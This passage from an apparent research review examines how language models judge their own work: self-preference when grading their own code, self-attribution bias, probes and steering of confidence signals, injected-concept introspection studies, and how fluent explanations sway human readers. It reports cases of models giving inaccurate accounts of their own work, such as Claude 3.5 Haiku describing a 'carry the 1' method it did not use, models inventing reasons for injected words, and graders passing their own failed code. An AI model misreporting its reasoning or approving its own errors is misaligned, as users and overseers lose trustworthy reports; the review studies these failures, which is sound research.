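LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. In total, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference.

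These results appear to count against the familiarity hypothesis, because if every model's own text is familiar to it and familiarity raises scores, nearly every model should favour itself. But the baseline doesn't remove general style preferences, although the researchers intended it to. Because it counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, it comes to about half the rate at which the grader makes a consistent choice, whatever style the grader prefers. A model that prefers long answers and writes them would therefore still seem to favour itself, while one that prefers long answers but writes short ones would seem to favour others. Familiarity could be raising scores in all twenty models, with style preferences outweighing it in some.

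### Self-preference in checkable tasks

A program can check the answers to some tasks, so researchers don't need a second opinion about quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used two such tasks in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. One required answers to follow precise instructions, such as using no commas, and the other required code to pass a set of tests. Twelve models produced answers, and each model then graded all the answers by deciding whether they met each instruction or passed each test.

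The researchers measured how often a grader wrongly passed failed outputs. They divided the rate for the grader's own failures by the average rate for failures from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, though the grader may be equally lenient to all models. The table gives the results for some of the models on code.

| Grader | Share of its own failures it passed | Share of unrelated models' failures it passed | Ratio |
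|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 2% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 51% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6% | 8% | 0.8 |

On the instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and few clearly differed from 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but it had wrongly passed only seven of its own failures, so this could easily be due to chance.

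GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code may partly reflect how hard its failures were to judge. It was the best programmer of the twelve models, and Pombal and colleagues found that stronger models' faults were harder to judge. They therefore recalculated the ratio within groups of answers that the twelve graders had found about equally hard. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups they report, and zero in the easiest, where it passed none of its own failures. They also compared GPT-5's code with Claude Sonnet's on the 209 tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was about 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failures as Sonnet's, though with so few tests the true figure could be from 3 to 13.

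Differences in difficulty therefore don't explain all of GPT-5's leniency towards itself, but it need not come from familiarity or recognition either. By the argument from shared weights, GPT-5 may approve its own faulty code because it still misunderstands the problem in the same way. It might then approve the code even if another model rewrote it in an unfamiliar style. GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass faulty code from GPT-oss-120B, a related OpenAI model, as faulty code from unrelated models. Related models might well share misunderstandings, although they might also share a style.

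More reasoning did not remove the bias. On the instructions, Claude Sonnet's verdicts were right 84% of the time at its default setting and 92% at each of three reasoning-effort settings, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. The higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that it missed more of its own failures, because the ratio also rises when a grader catches more of other models' failures.

Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours its own output depends on the task. It graded its own code more leniently than other models' code, but of the models in Yang and colleagues' experiment, it had the strongest preference for other models' answers to everyday requests.

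### Tests of familiarity

Pombal and colleagues tested the familiarity hypothesis on the nine graders whose token probabilities they could obtain. For each grader, they sorted all the answers into four equal groups by perplexity and measured self-preference within each group. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the self-preference ratio should be close to 1 when the grader's own answers and other models' answers are about equally predictable.

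In the group with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 for code, so clear self-preference remained. It was 1.03 for a third task, grading medical advice, and 0.94 for the instructions. The last figure is what the familiarity hypothesis predicts, although graders had shown little self-preference on the instructions to begin with.

The other three groups contained too few of the graders' own answers to give reliable ratios. This supports the first part of the hypothesis, that models' own text usually has low perplexity for them. A quarter of all the answers is a broad group, though, and a grader's own answers may still have been more predictable than the others in it. Closer matching might have reduced the ratio for code further.

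The second part of the hypothesis, that graders favour text with low perplexity, doesn't require the grader to have written any of the text. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Fairness or Fluency?*, using exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. They asked models to choose between a right and a wrong answer, and in some cases one answer was in English and the other in another language. Most graders leaned towards the English answer when the question was in English, although the researchers had told them to ignore the language.

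English is probably more predictable than Yoruba to most models, so low perplexity could explain this preference. The researchers measured the correlation between how strongly a grader preferred one answer and the difference in perplexity between the two answers. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for grading in many languages, the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. It was negative because the grader tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity. Perplexity therefore accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference, which is the square of the correlation.

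The language of an answer also affected preference, even when the difference in perplexity was the same. This effect was largest for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese.

These correlations may be too low. An answer can have high perplexity just because it is phrased differently from the grader's usual replies, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the grader's usual style before measuring it. They acknowledge that the rewriting was imperfect and probably added noise, which would weaken the measured link. Still, the results suggest that perplexity has some influence on graders but is far from the main factor in their choices.

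### Recognition and labels

Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine graders whether they had written each answer. For code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers that a grader recognised as its own and 0.72 for its own answers that it did not recognise. The ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 for medical advice, and 1.16 and 1.09 for the instructions, where the two were not clearly different.

Recognition therefore separated the cases with and without self-preference more clearly than perplexity did, at least for code. But it may not have caused the self-preference. A grader might label code as its own because it has already judged the code to be correct, in which case the favourable judgement would lead to the recognition.

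Researchers can use labels to establish the direction of cause, because they assign the labels themselves. Chae and colleagues designed an experiment that gave the graders no writing style to recognise. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 sentences that each described an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model picked the 20 it judged most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

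The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, with the source of each hidden. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other grader also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each grader, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to practically zero when they left out two graders that gave almost every selection one of two neighbouring scores.

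In the second part of the experiment, the researchers chose pairs of selections, one made by the grader and one by another model, that the grader had scored almost equally. They showed the grader each selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Selections scored an average of 0.43 points higher when labelled as the grader's own, whoever had made them. The real source made a difference of only 0.02 points.

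Six of the ten models scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, compared with their earlier ratings without labels. For Claude Opus 4.7, only the increase was clear, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease was.

Chae and colleagues conclude that familiarity was not a substantial cause of self-preference in their experiments. The unlabelled ratings are weak evidence for this, because the researchers did not measure perplexity. No grader had written the sentences, so a model's own selection was familiar only in that it contained the sentences the model tended to pick. The labelled ratings are much better evidence for a narrower conclusion, that familiarity did not cause the difference in scores between labels, since the selection was the same under both. Familiarity could still matter when a grader reads its own prose without a label.

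A label can also raise some scores while lowering others. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the grader's own raised scores for novelty and excitement by 0.2 points or slightly more on a ten-point scale, but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.1. The label may trigger assumptions about what a language model's proposals are like, which would make the effect closer to a stereotype than to favouritism.

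### Rating code the model has just written

When a model checks its own answer in a chat, the answer appears as its previous reply, so no label is needed to mark it as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this placement affects the model's judgement. They had models write patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems. Each model then rated how likely its patch was to be correct, and the researchers ran the software's own tests to check.

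They asked for the rating in three ways. In one, the model saw its patch in a new conversation, as part of a user's message. In another, the user asked for the rating immediately after the model wrote the patch. In the third, the model wrote the patch and the rating in a single reply. The table shows how well GPT-5's ratings separated working patches from failing ones.

| Where GPT-5 rated its own patch | AUROC |
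|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Next turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| Same reply | 0.89 |

The ratings became less useful mainly because GPT-5 gave higher scores to patches that failed, while its ratings of working patches changed less. The researchers call this self-attribution bias, meaning that a model rates the same work more favourably when the conversation implies that the model produced it.

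Presenting a patch as the model's own reply was not enough to cause the bias. When GPT-5's patches appeared as if Claude Sonnet 4 had written them, Claude's ratings still had an AUROC of 0.99. The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch and the patch also appeared as its own reply.

These results are also evidence against a strong effect of familiarity. GPT-5's patches should have been familiar to it in the new conversation too, yet it separated good ones from bad ones almost perfectly there, with an AUROC of 0.99. But for the AUROC to be that high, most of the failing patches must have been easy to identify. Familiarity might do more harm when errors are subtle, as many of GPT-5's were in the code that Pombal and colleagues used.

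The cause of self-attribution bias is still unclear. The model may recognise the patch as its own, or it may tend to continue a conversation consistently. If an earlier reply presented the patch as the solution, a favourable rating fits that reply better than an admission that the patch doesn't work. The self-correction blind spot could have a similar cause. In a related test, in which models rated the security risks of code, giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias.

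In that test, Khullar and colleagues also showed models the code in a new conversation and told them who had written it. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of one another on a scale from 0 to 10, and Khullar and colleagues conclude that explicit labels have little effect. Their figures are compatible with those of Chae and colleagues, though the conclusions seem to conflict. Half a point is 5% of the scale, and Chae and colleagues' 0.43 points are about 7% of a range from 1 to 7. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of labels small because the conversation itself had a much larger one. Labels may also matter more for questions of taste, such as whether a story is worth telling, than for whether code is safe.

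### Finding faults in one's own reasoning

In all these experiments, models give a score or a verdict on a whole answer or on one requirement. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how well models find the faulty steps in their own reasoning and in other models'. Six models answered questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds, and wrote out their reasoning. Human annotators, with help from other models, marked the wrong steps, such as a claim to have heard a sound that wasn't there. The six models then judged every step.

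Four of the six models were worse at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning, and two were better. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best critics overall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may be less able to reject a flawed assumption when it made that assumption itself.

That explanation is plausible, especially for sound, because a model that mishears a word while answering will probably mishear it again while checking. But stronger models may also make subtler mistakes, and this comparison, unlike Pombal and colleagues', doesn't account for that. Qwen3-Omni-30B could do worse at critiquing its own reasoning just because its errors are harder for any critic to find.

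The same experiment shows that a model can be good at answering questions without being good at judging answers. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was relatively good at answering the questions but scored only 42.1 as a critic, compared with 37.2 for random verdicts. Gemma-3n-E4B gave weaker answers but was a better critic, scoring 49.7. A model that writes well can therefore judge its own text poorly without any self-preference, because it is a poor judge of text in general.

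### What remains of the familiarity hypothesis

Most of the evidence is now against the claim that a model approves its own errors mainly because the text is familiar to it. Many models don't favour their own text, and a label or the layout of a conversation can change a model's judgement of the same work. Self-preference is strongest in GPT-5's grading of code, but misunderstandings shared by the writer and the grader explain that at least as well as familiarity does.

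A weaker form of the hypothesis remains possible, in which predictable text gets somewhat better marks and familiarity is one of several causes of self-preference. An experiment by Chen and colleagues is consistent with this. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same lively style, with little change to the content. Before the rewriting, Llama-3.1-8B picked its own answers 18.7 percentage points more often than the gold judgement did. Afterwards, the difference was 7.2 points. But rewriting makes a model's text both less predictable and harder to recognise, so the result supports both hypotheses. A better test would change a text's predictability while keeping its meaning, and would tell the grader who wrote it so that recognition could not vary.

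None of these experiments isolates fluency, and perplexity is an unreliable substitute for it. It is therefore still unknown whether fluent prose misleads a model as well as its readers.

Someone who wants a model to check its own work can most easily change the conversation, by pasting the answer into a new chat without saying who wrote it. The answer is then no longer labelled as the model's own or presented as part of a reply it is continuing. If the model has the same misunderstanding in every chat, a grader from a different model family is a better choice, though not a complete remedy. When Pombal and colleagues had five models from different families vote on GPT-5's code, the self-preference ratio fell from 20 to about 4.

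## Measurements of confidence and error signals inside the model

When a model approves its own faulty code, we can't tell from the verdict whether the model had no sign of the error or had one and failed to use it. Researchers can sometimes find out by examining the numbers the model computes before it answers. These measurements help them distinguish whether information about the error is present in the model, whether the model uses it, and whether the model reports it in its written answer.

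### Reading activations and altering them

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token has a list of numbers, called activations, which hold what the model has computed so far. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that appears in much of this research, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each list.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. To build one for errors, they have a model answer many questions, record its activations at a chosen token and layer, and mark each answer right or wrong. The probe usually has the form

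estimated chance of being right = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

A working probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, since a probe can pick up patterns that have no effect on the output. To test for use, researchers alter the activations and check whether the output changes. They can push the activations in a chosen direction (steering) or replace them with activations from another run (patching) or with an average (ablation). If this changes the output, and the same alteration at a neighbouring token doesn't, the model was probably using the information at the original token.

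### A confidence signal stored after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used these methods to test when a model computes its verbal confidence. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 received a trivia question and its own short answer, followed by a line break, instructions for rating its confidence, and a colon. It then gave the rating. The activations at the line break can depend only on the text before it. If altering them changes the rating, the model must have begun assessing the answer before it reached the request for a rating.

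The researchers subtracted the average activations for answers with low ratings from the average for answers with high ratings, and used the difference to steer the model. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the ratings most in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

Blanking out the answer by replacing its activations with averages reduced the model's confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at only the line break recovered part of the lost confidence.

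These results might mean only that the line break holds a copy of the answer. To rule this out, the researchers swapped the line break's activations between questions. Replacing the activations for a confident answer with those for a doubtful one lowered the confident answer's rating, although the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. Swapping activations between two confident answers changed the ratings much less.

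Finally, they cut links between tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the link from the line break to the colon changed up to 21% of the ratings. Blocking the links from the question and answer to the colon changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The colon therefore seems to retrieve an assessment that the model has already made. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the link from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the signal could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

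The main results held for a smaller Qwen model, for mathematics and exam questions, and largely for Magistral, a reasoning model.

The stored signal also differs from the token log-probabilities. Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in verbal confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Altering the activations just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, didn't affect the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. In this experiment, however, verbal confidence was slightly worse than average log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

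### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists distinguish two models of confidence. In a first-order model, the signal that selects an answer also sets the confidence in it. If a language model worked this way and gave "Sydney" a probability of 60% as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 40%, it would answer "Sydney" with 60% confidence, and checking the same signal again wouldn't change the answer. In a second-order model, a partly separate evaluation follows the answer and can contradict it. The evaluation might rate Canberra higher, much as a person who can't recall a name may recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

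Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, argue that a first-order system can't detect its own errors. This claim is too strong, because a system whose best answer had only a 30% chance of being right could infer that the answer was probably wrong. A better test is whether the model's verdicts depend on anything beyond the log-probabilities.

The researchers had Gemma 3 answer 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most likely token. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second answer. Among the wrong answers, log-probabilities predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. The verbal confidence it had given earlier was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.74. These figures favour the second-order model.

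Gemma was still not a reliable critic when it evaluated its answers separately. It approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its d′ was 1.67, close to that of the imaginary Critic A, but it objected much less often. At these rates, an answer it rejected had about an 84% chance of being wrong, while approval lowered the chance of error only from about 25% to 18%. Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, with a d′ of 2.57 even for the most plausible ones, although these may have been easier to recognise as wrong than its own errors.

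Gemma's second answers were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for its first answers. It improved without an answer key, whereas Huang and colleagues found no such gain on reasoning problems in 2023. Gemma changed nearly all of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27% of the wrong answers it had approved.

### Readiness to commit, or knowledge of the truth

A probe at the line break predicted Gemma's verdicts on its own answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.986), using activations from before the model was asked to check them. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has more information about its own accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. But the probe predicted the verdicts, not whether the answers were correct, and Gemma approved two-thirds of its errors.

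In the later study that found verbal confidence to reflect readiness to commit, Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations just after an answer. One predicted whether the model would later stand by the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66. Combining the model's verbal confidence with its log-probabilities predicted correctness about as well as the second probe, so that probe revealed no extra information about errors in those activations.

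The direction in the activations that marked the decision was almost at right angles to the one that marked correctness (cosine −0.01). Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 towards low confidence, along the part of the verbal-confidence direction that was unrelated to log-probabilities, and the model withheld more answers. The model therefore uses the signal, but the signal predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right.

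Patching supports the same conclusion for error detection. When Kumaran and colleagues blanked out Gemma 3's answers, its d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on a sample of questions. Restoring the activations at the line break raised it to 0.89. Removing only those activations did not impair error detection, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. Probes could also predict the verdict from some later tokens, but restoring the activations there had no effect, so a probe alone can't establish that the model uses the information the probe detects.

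The stored signal may contain some information about which errors the model can correct. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither its verbal confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which new answers were right, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.53. A probe reached 0.61, which is better than chance but not very useful. Probes did better for Qwen (0.77) and for Gemma on a task about whether one statement follows from another (0.86). But the directions that marked correctable errors in the two tasks were nearly unrelated, so each task would probably need its own probe.

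### Information that the written answer omits

Other probes have predicted errors better than the models' own judgements did. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) compared several signals in three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models, with the probe applied to the last token of each answer.

| Questions | Log-probability | P(True) | Probe |
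|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probe's advantage was largest on popular misconceptions, where Phalod had also found self-checks to be weak. This suggests that a model's activations can contain signs that an answer is unreliable even when the model repeats a myth. But the probe, unlike the other two signals, was trained on answers already marked right or wrong. It may have learned to recognise the kinds of question that tend to produce myths, which it could do even if the model had no information that its answer was false.

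A probe can predict failure before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used activations at the last token of each of 444 programming tasks to predict whether the model's first program would pass its tests. The AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on the length of the task description. This could help a system decide when to ask for assistance. But no program existed yet, so the signal can't have been about a particular mistake. It is probably closer to the sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found many models share.

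### Where probes fail

A probe for errors is most useful if it works on tasks whose answers nobody has marked. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested this with two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and judged each one with a single "Yes" or "No". The verdicts were only 57% to 74% accurate when right and wrong programs counted equally. The researchers then trained probes to predict which verdicts were right.

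On algorithmic puzzles, the probe for gpt-oss had an AUROC of 0.83, while the model's confidence in its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.57. On practical tasks that use software libraries, the same probe scored 0.48, no better than guessing. A probe trained on the practical tasks themselves scored only 0.51, so poor transfer alone doesn't explain the drop. Poor transfer is clearer for Qwen3-Coder, where a probe trained on the practical tasks scored 0.64 on them, but one trained on the puzzles scored 0.48. Changing only the programming language lowered scores less, from an average of about 0.77 to 0.67 for both models.

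Probes that predicted whether a program was correct transferred better, but mainly by detecting hard problems. Their AUROCs were only about 0.6 when ranking programs written for the same problem in a new language. Such a probe can help a user decide which problems need checking, but it is much less useful for choosing between two solutions to the same problem.

Campos and colleagues also looked for the part of the activations that controls the verdict. They copied a small part of the activations from one program's run into another's and checked whether the verdict transferred too. In some layers of gpt-oss, the verdict transferred more than 90% of the time. Yet in a new programming language, the same part of the activations predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. So a signal can control a model's judgement while containing almost no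 information about whether that judgement is correct.

Probes have also done badly at locating errors, which a written critique needs to do. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two kinds of probe scored below a simple length-based rule in all 20 runs.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Probes concern whether an answer is right, but a self-assessment can also describe how the model reached the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) checked such a description against the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built an approximate copy of the model from features, components that each tend to respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. They then traced which features led to an answer and tested some of the results by altering the original model.

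When asked to add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a number near 92. The other found only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Of the numbers near 92, only 95 ends in 5, so combining them gave the right answer.

The researchers checked the last-digit route in a different text, where the same feature helped the model predict the year 1995 in a citation. When they replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

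They also asked the model for the sum in one word, and then asked how it had got the answer. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9. This is the method taught in schools, but the tracing showed the same two routes as before and no sign of carrying.

The explanation is clear and its arithmetic is correct, so a reader could use it to check that the answer is 95, but it is mostly false as a report of what the model did. Only the sum of 6 and 9 resembles a step that the model took. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its method of adding developed because it produced good predictions. The model would probably have given the same explanation whichever method it had used, so this is a good example of performed self-assessment.

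The example can't show how often such false reports occur. The researchers chose it because the tracing worked, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The copy is also imperfect, so the model may use a carrying step that the copy lacks.

### Concepts placed in a model's activations

Other experiments suggest that models can sometimes report accurately on their internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tests whether a model notices when a known concept is added to its activations. To represent a word such as "bread", the paper takes the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. It then adds the result to the model's activations while the model answers a question about whether it detects an "injected thought".

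A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, and named it correctly. The order mattered because the injection might have made the model write "bread", and the model could then have inferred from its own text that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a simple bias towards "yes".

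Even a successful report may be partly invented. In one trial, Opus 4.1 correctly identified a concept related to shouting, and added that it seemed "overly intense" and stood out unnaturally. The paper warns that these details may be embellishments, because the experiment could verify only that the model had detected a concept and named it correctly.

Two studies from 2026 reproduced the effect in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* tested 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, counting only intelligible replies, but neither named the concept correctly in more than 14% of cases. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. This suggests that the models could detect something unusual without identifying it. The paper compares this to an influential theory of human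 introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up the details.

The same study found a bias that simpler controls had missed. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it did better, an injection made it claim to feel that it had hands 29% of the time. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect, but the bias does make any single report hard to trust.

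*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced Gemma 3's detection of injected concepts to two groups of features. The first group responds to unusual activations and suppresses the second, which otherwise leads the model to answer "No". Naming the concept depends mostly on different mechanisms in later layers. Before its assistant training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without first appeared with preference training. Preference training can therefore help make self-reports depend on the facts, even though it can also reward them for sounding good.

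Assistant training also seems to hide some of this ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from zero to 7%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models' output probabilities can reflect an injection that their written answers usually omit or deny.

These concepts were not mistakes in the models' work, so the detection rates don't show how often a model could report a real error. Another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* comes closer to ordinary self-assessment. The researcher forced a model to reply with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude models normally said it was an accident. But if he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say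 it had intended the word, and it made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect.

The model therefore used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own. Its written answer partly reported the result, but the reason it gave was false. If other models make a similar check, they may reject an error that a researcher has planted in their reply more readily than one they were already inclined to make. Experiments with planted errors, such as Tsui's, could then overstate how well models correct their own mistakes.

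## Experiments on how fluent explanations affect human readers

Users can't see a model's activations, so they have to judge its answer and any self-assessment from the text alone. Their judgements depend partly on how easy the text is to read.

### Ease of reading and judgements of truth

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in a statement processing fluency. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, varied it using only colour. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at the rate expected by chance, and the easier ones significantly more often.

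The effect was small, at d = 0.13, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and a meta-analysis of 70 studies found a larger effect for repetition, at d = 0.49. Colour is also very different from prose style. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a closer experiment, in which people found an aphorism more believable when it rhymed. They believed "Birds of a feather flock together" more than a version ending in "conjointly", though the two mean the same. This resembles the effect that the familiarity hypothesis proposes for model graders.

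People can also learn to distrust statements that are easy to read. In another experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, every easily read statement in a training phase was false, and participants then judged easily read statements true less often than hard-to-read ones. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found this reversal harder to produce when the training used repetition instead of colour. Readers could presumably learn to distrust a chatbot's smooth prose too, but only if they found out which of its answers were wrong.

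### Why polish means less when it costs nothing

Reber and Unkelbach defend the use of fluency as a cue. If most of the statements a person has met are true, then most statements that feel familiar are true, and trusting them works better than guessing. Their calculation assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, which gives

P(true | fluent) = P(true).

On that assumption, fluency doesn't help the reader separate true statements from false ones, any more than Critic B's flags did. The reader is right only because most statements are true. Reber and Unkelbach note that fluency would be a better cue if false statements were less fluent, which they think is plausible.

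Among human writers, right explanations are probably often more likely to be polished than wrong ones, because a clear, well-organised explanation of a tax rule, for example, takes effort and some knowledge of tax. Suppose that 70% of such explanations are right, and that 80% of the right ones are polished but only 40% of the wrong ones (all three figures are invented). Polish then doubles the odds that an explanation is right, from 7/3 to 14/3, which is a probability of 82%. A language model that is also right 70% of the time might polish 98% of its explanations, whether they are right or wrong. Polish then doesn't change the odds, and the probability stays at 70%. A reader who judges the model's polished explanations as if a person had written them will be overconfident by 12 percentage points.

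### The illusion of explanatory depth

Readers may also overrate their own understanding. In experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), which *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, and claimed less understanding afterwards. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. The result is known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

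The cause of this illusion is less certain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) reports that people also rate their understanding lower after explaining something unrelated, so the drop need not come from discovering a particular gap in their knowledge.

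These experiments concern people's own explanations, not ones they have read. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that easy access to answers from AI and other outside sources will make the illusion worse, but it argues for this without measuring it. The experiments suggest a simple precaution of putting a chatbot's explanation aside and trying to repeat it from memory before relying on it.

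### Longer explanations and reader confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can tell from a model's explanation if its answer is right. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's response and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence scores taken from each model's token probabilities, which the readers did not see.

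In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 read responses that the models had been asked to write with three degrees of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") and at three lengths. The table gives AUROCs, which measure how well each source of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Model's probabilities | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers, with wording matched to the probabilities |
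|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers did only slightly better than guessing, and they overestimated how reliable the exam answers were. For GPT-3.5, the readers' expected calibration error was 0.26, compared with 0.10 for the model's probabilities. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not measurably better at judging answers about it.

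Readers trusted GPT-3.5's long explanations (median 115 words) more than its short ones (median 34), and trusted both more than responses of about 9 words that gave only the answer and a degree of certainty. The extra length raised their confidence in right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so it didn't help them tell the two apart. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest responses.

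Readers also gave much lower estimates when a response began with "I am not sure". This is why matching the wording to the model's probabilities helps, but the last column of the table comes from a simulation. Steyvers and colleagues kept the ratings where the wording happened to match and discarded the rest, so no reader saw a set of responses worded to match. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results, which overstates the benefit. Still, GPT-3.5's average over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, well above the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

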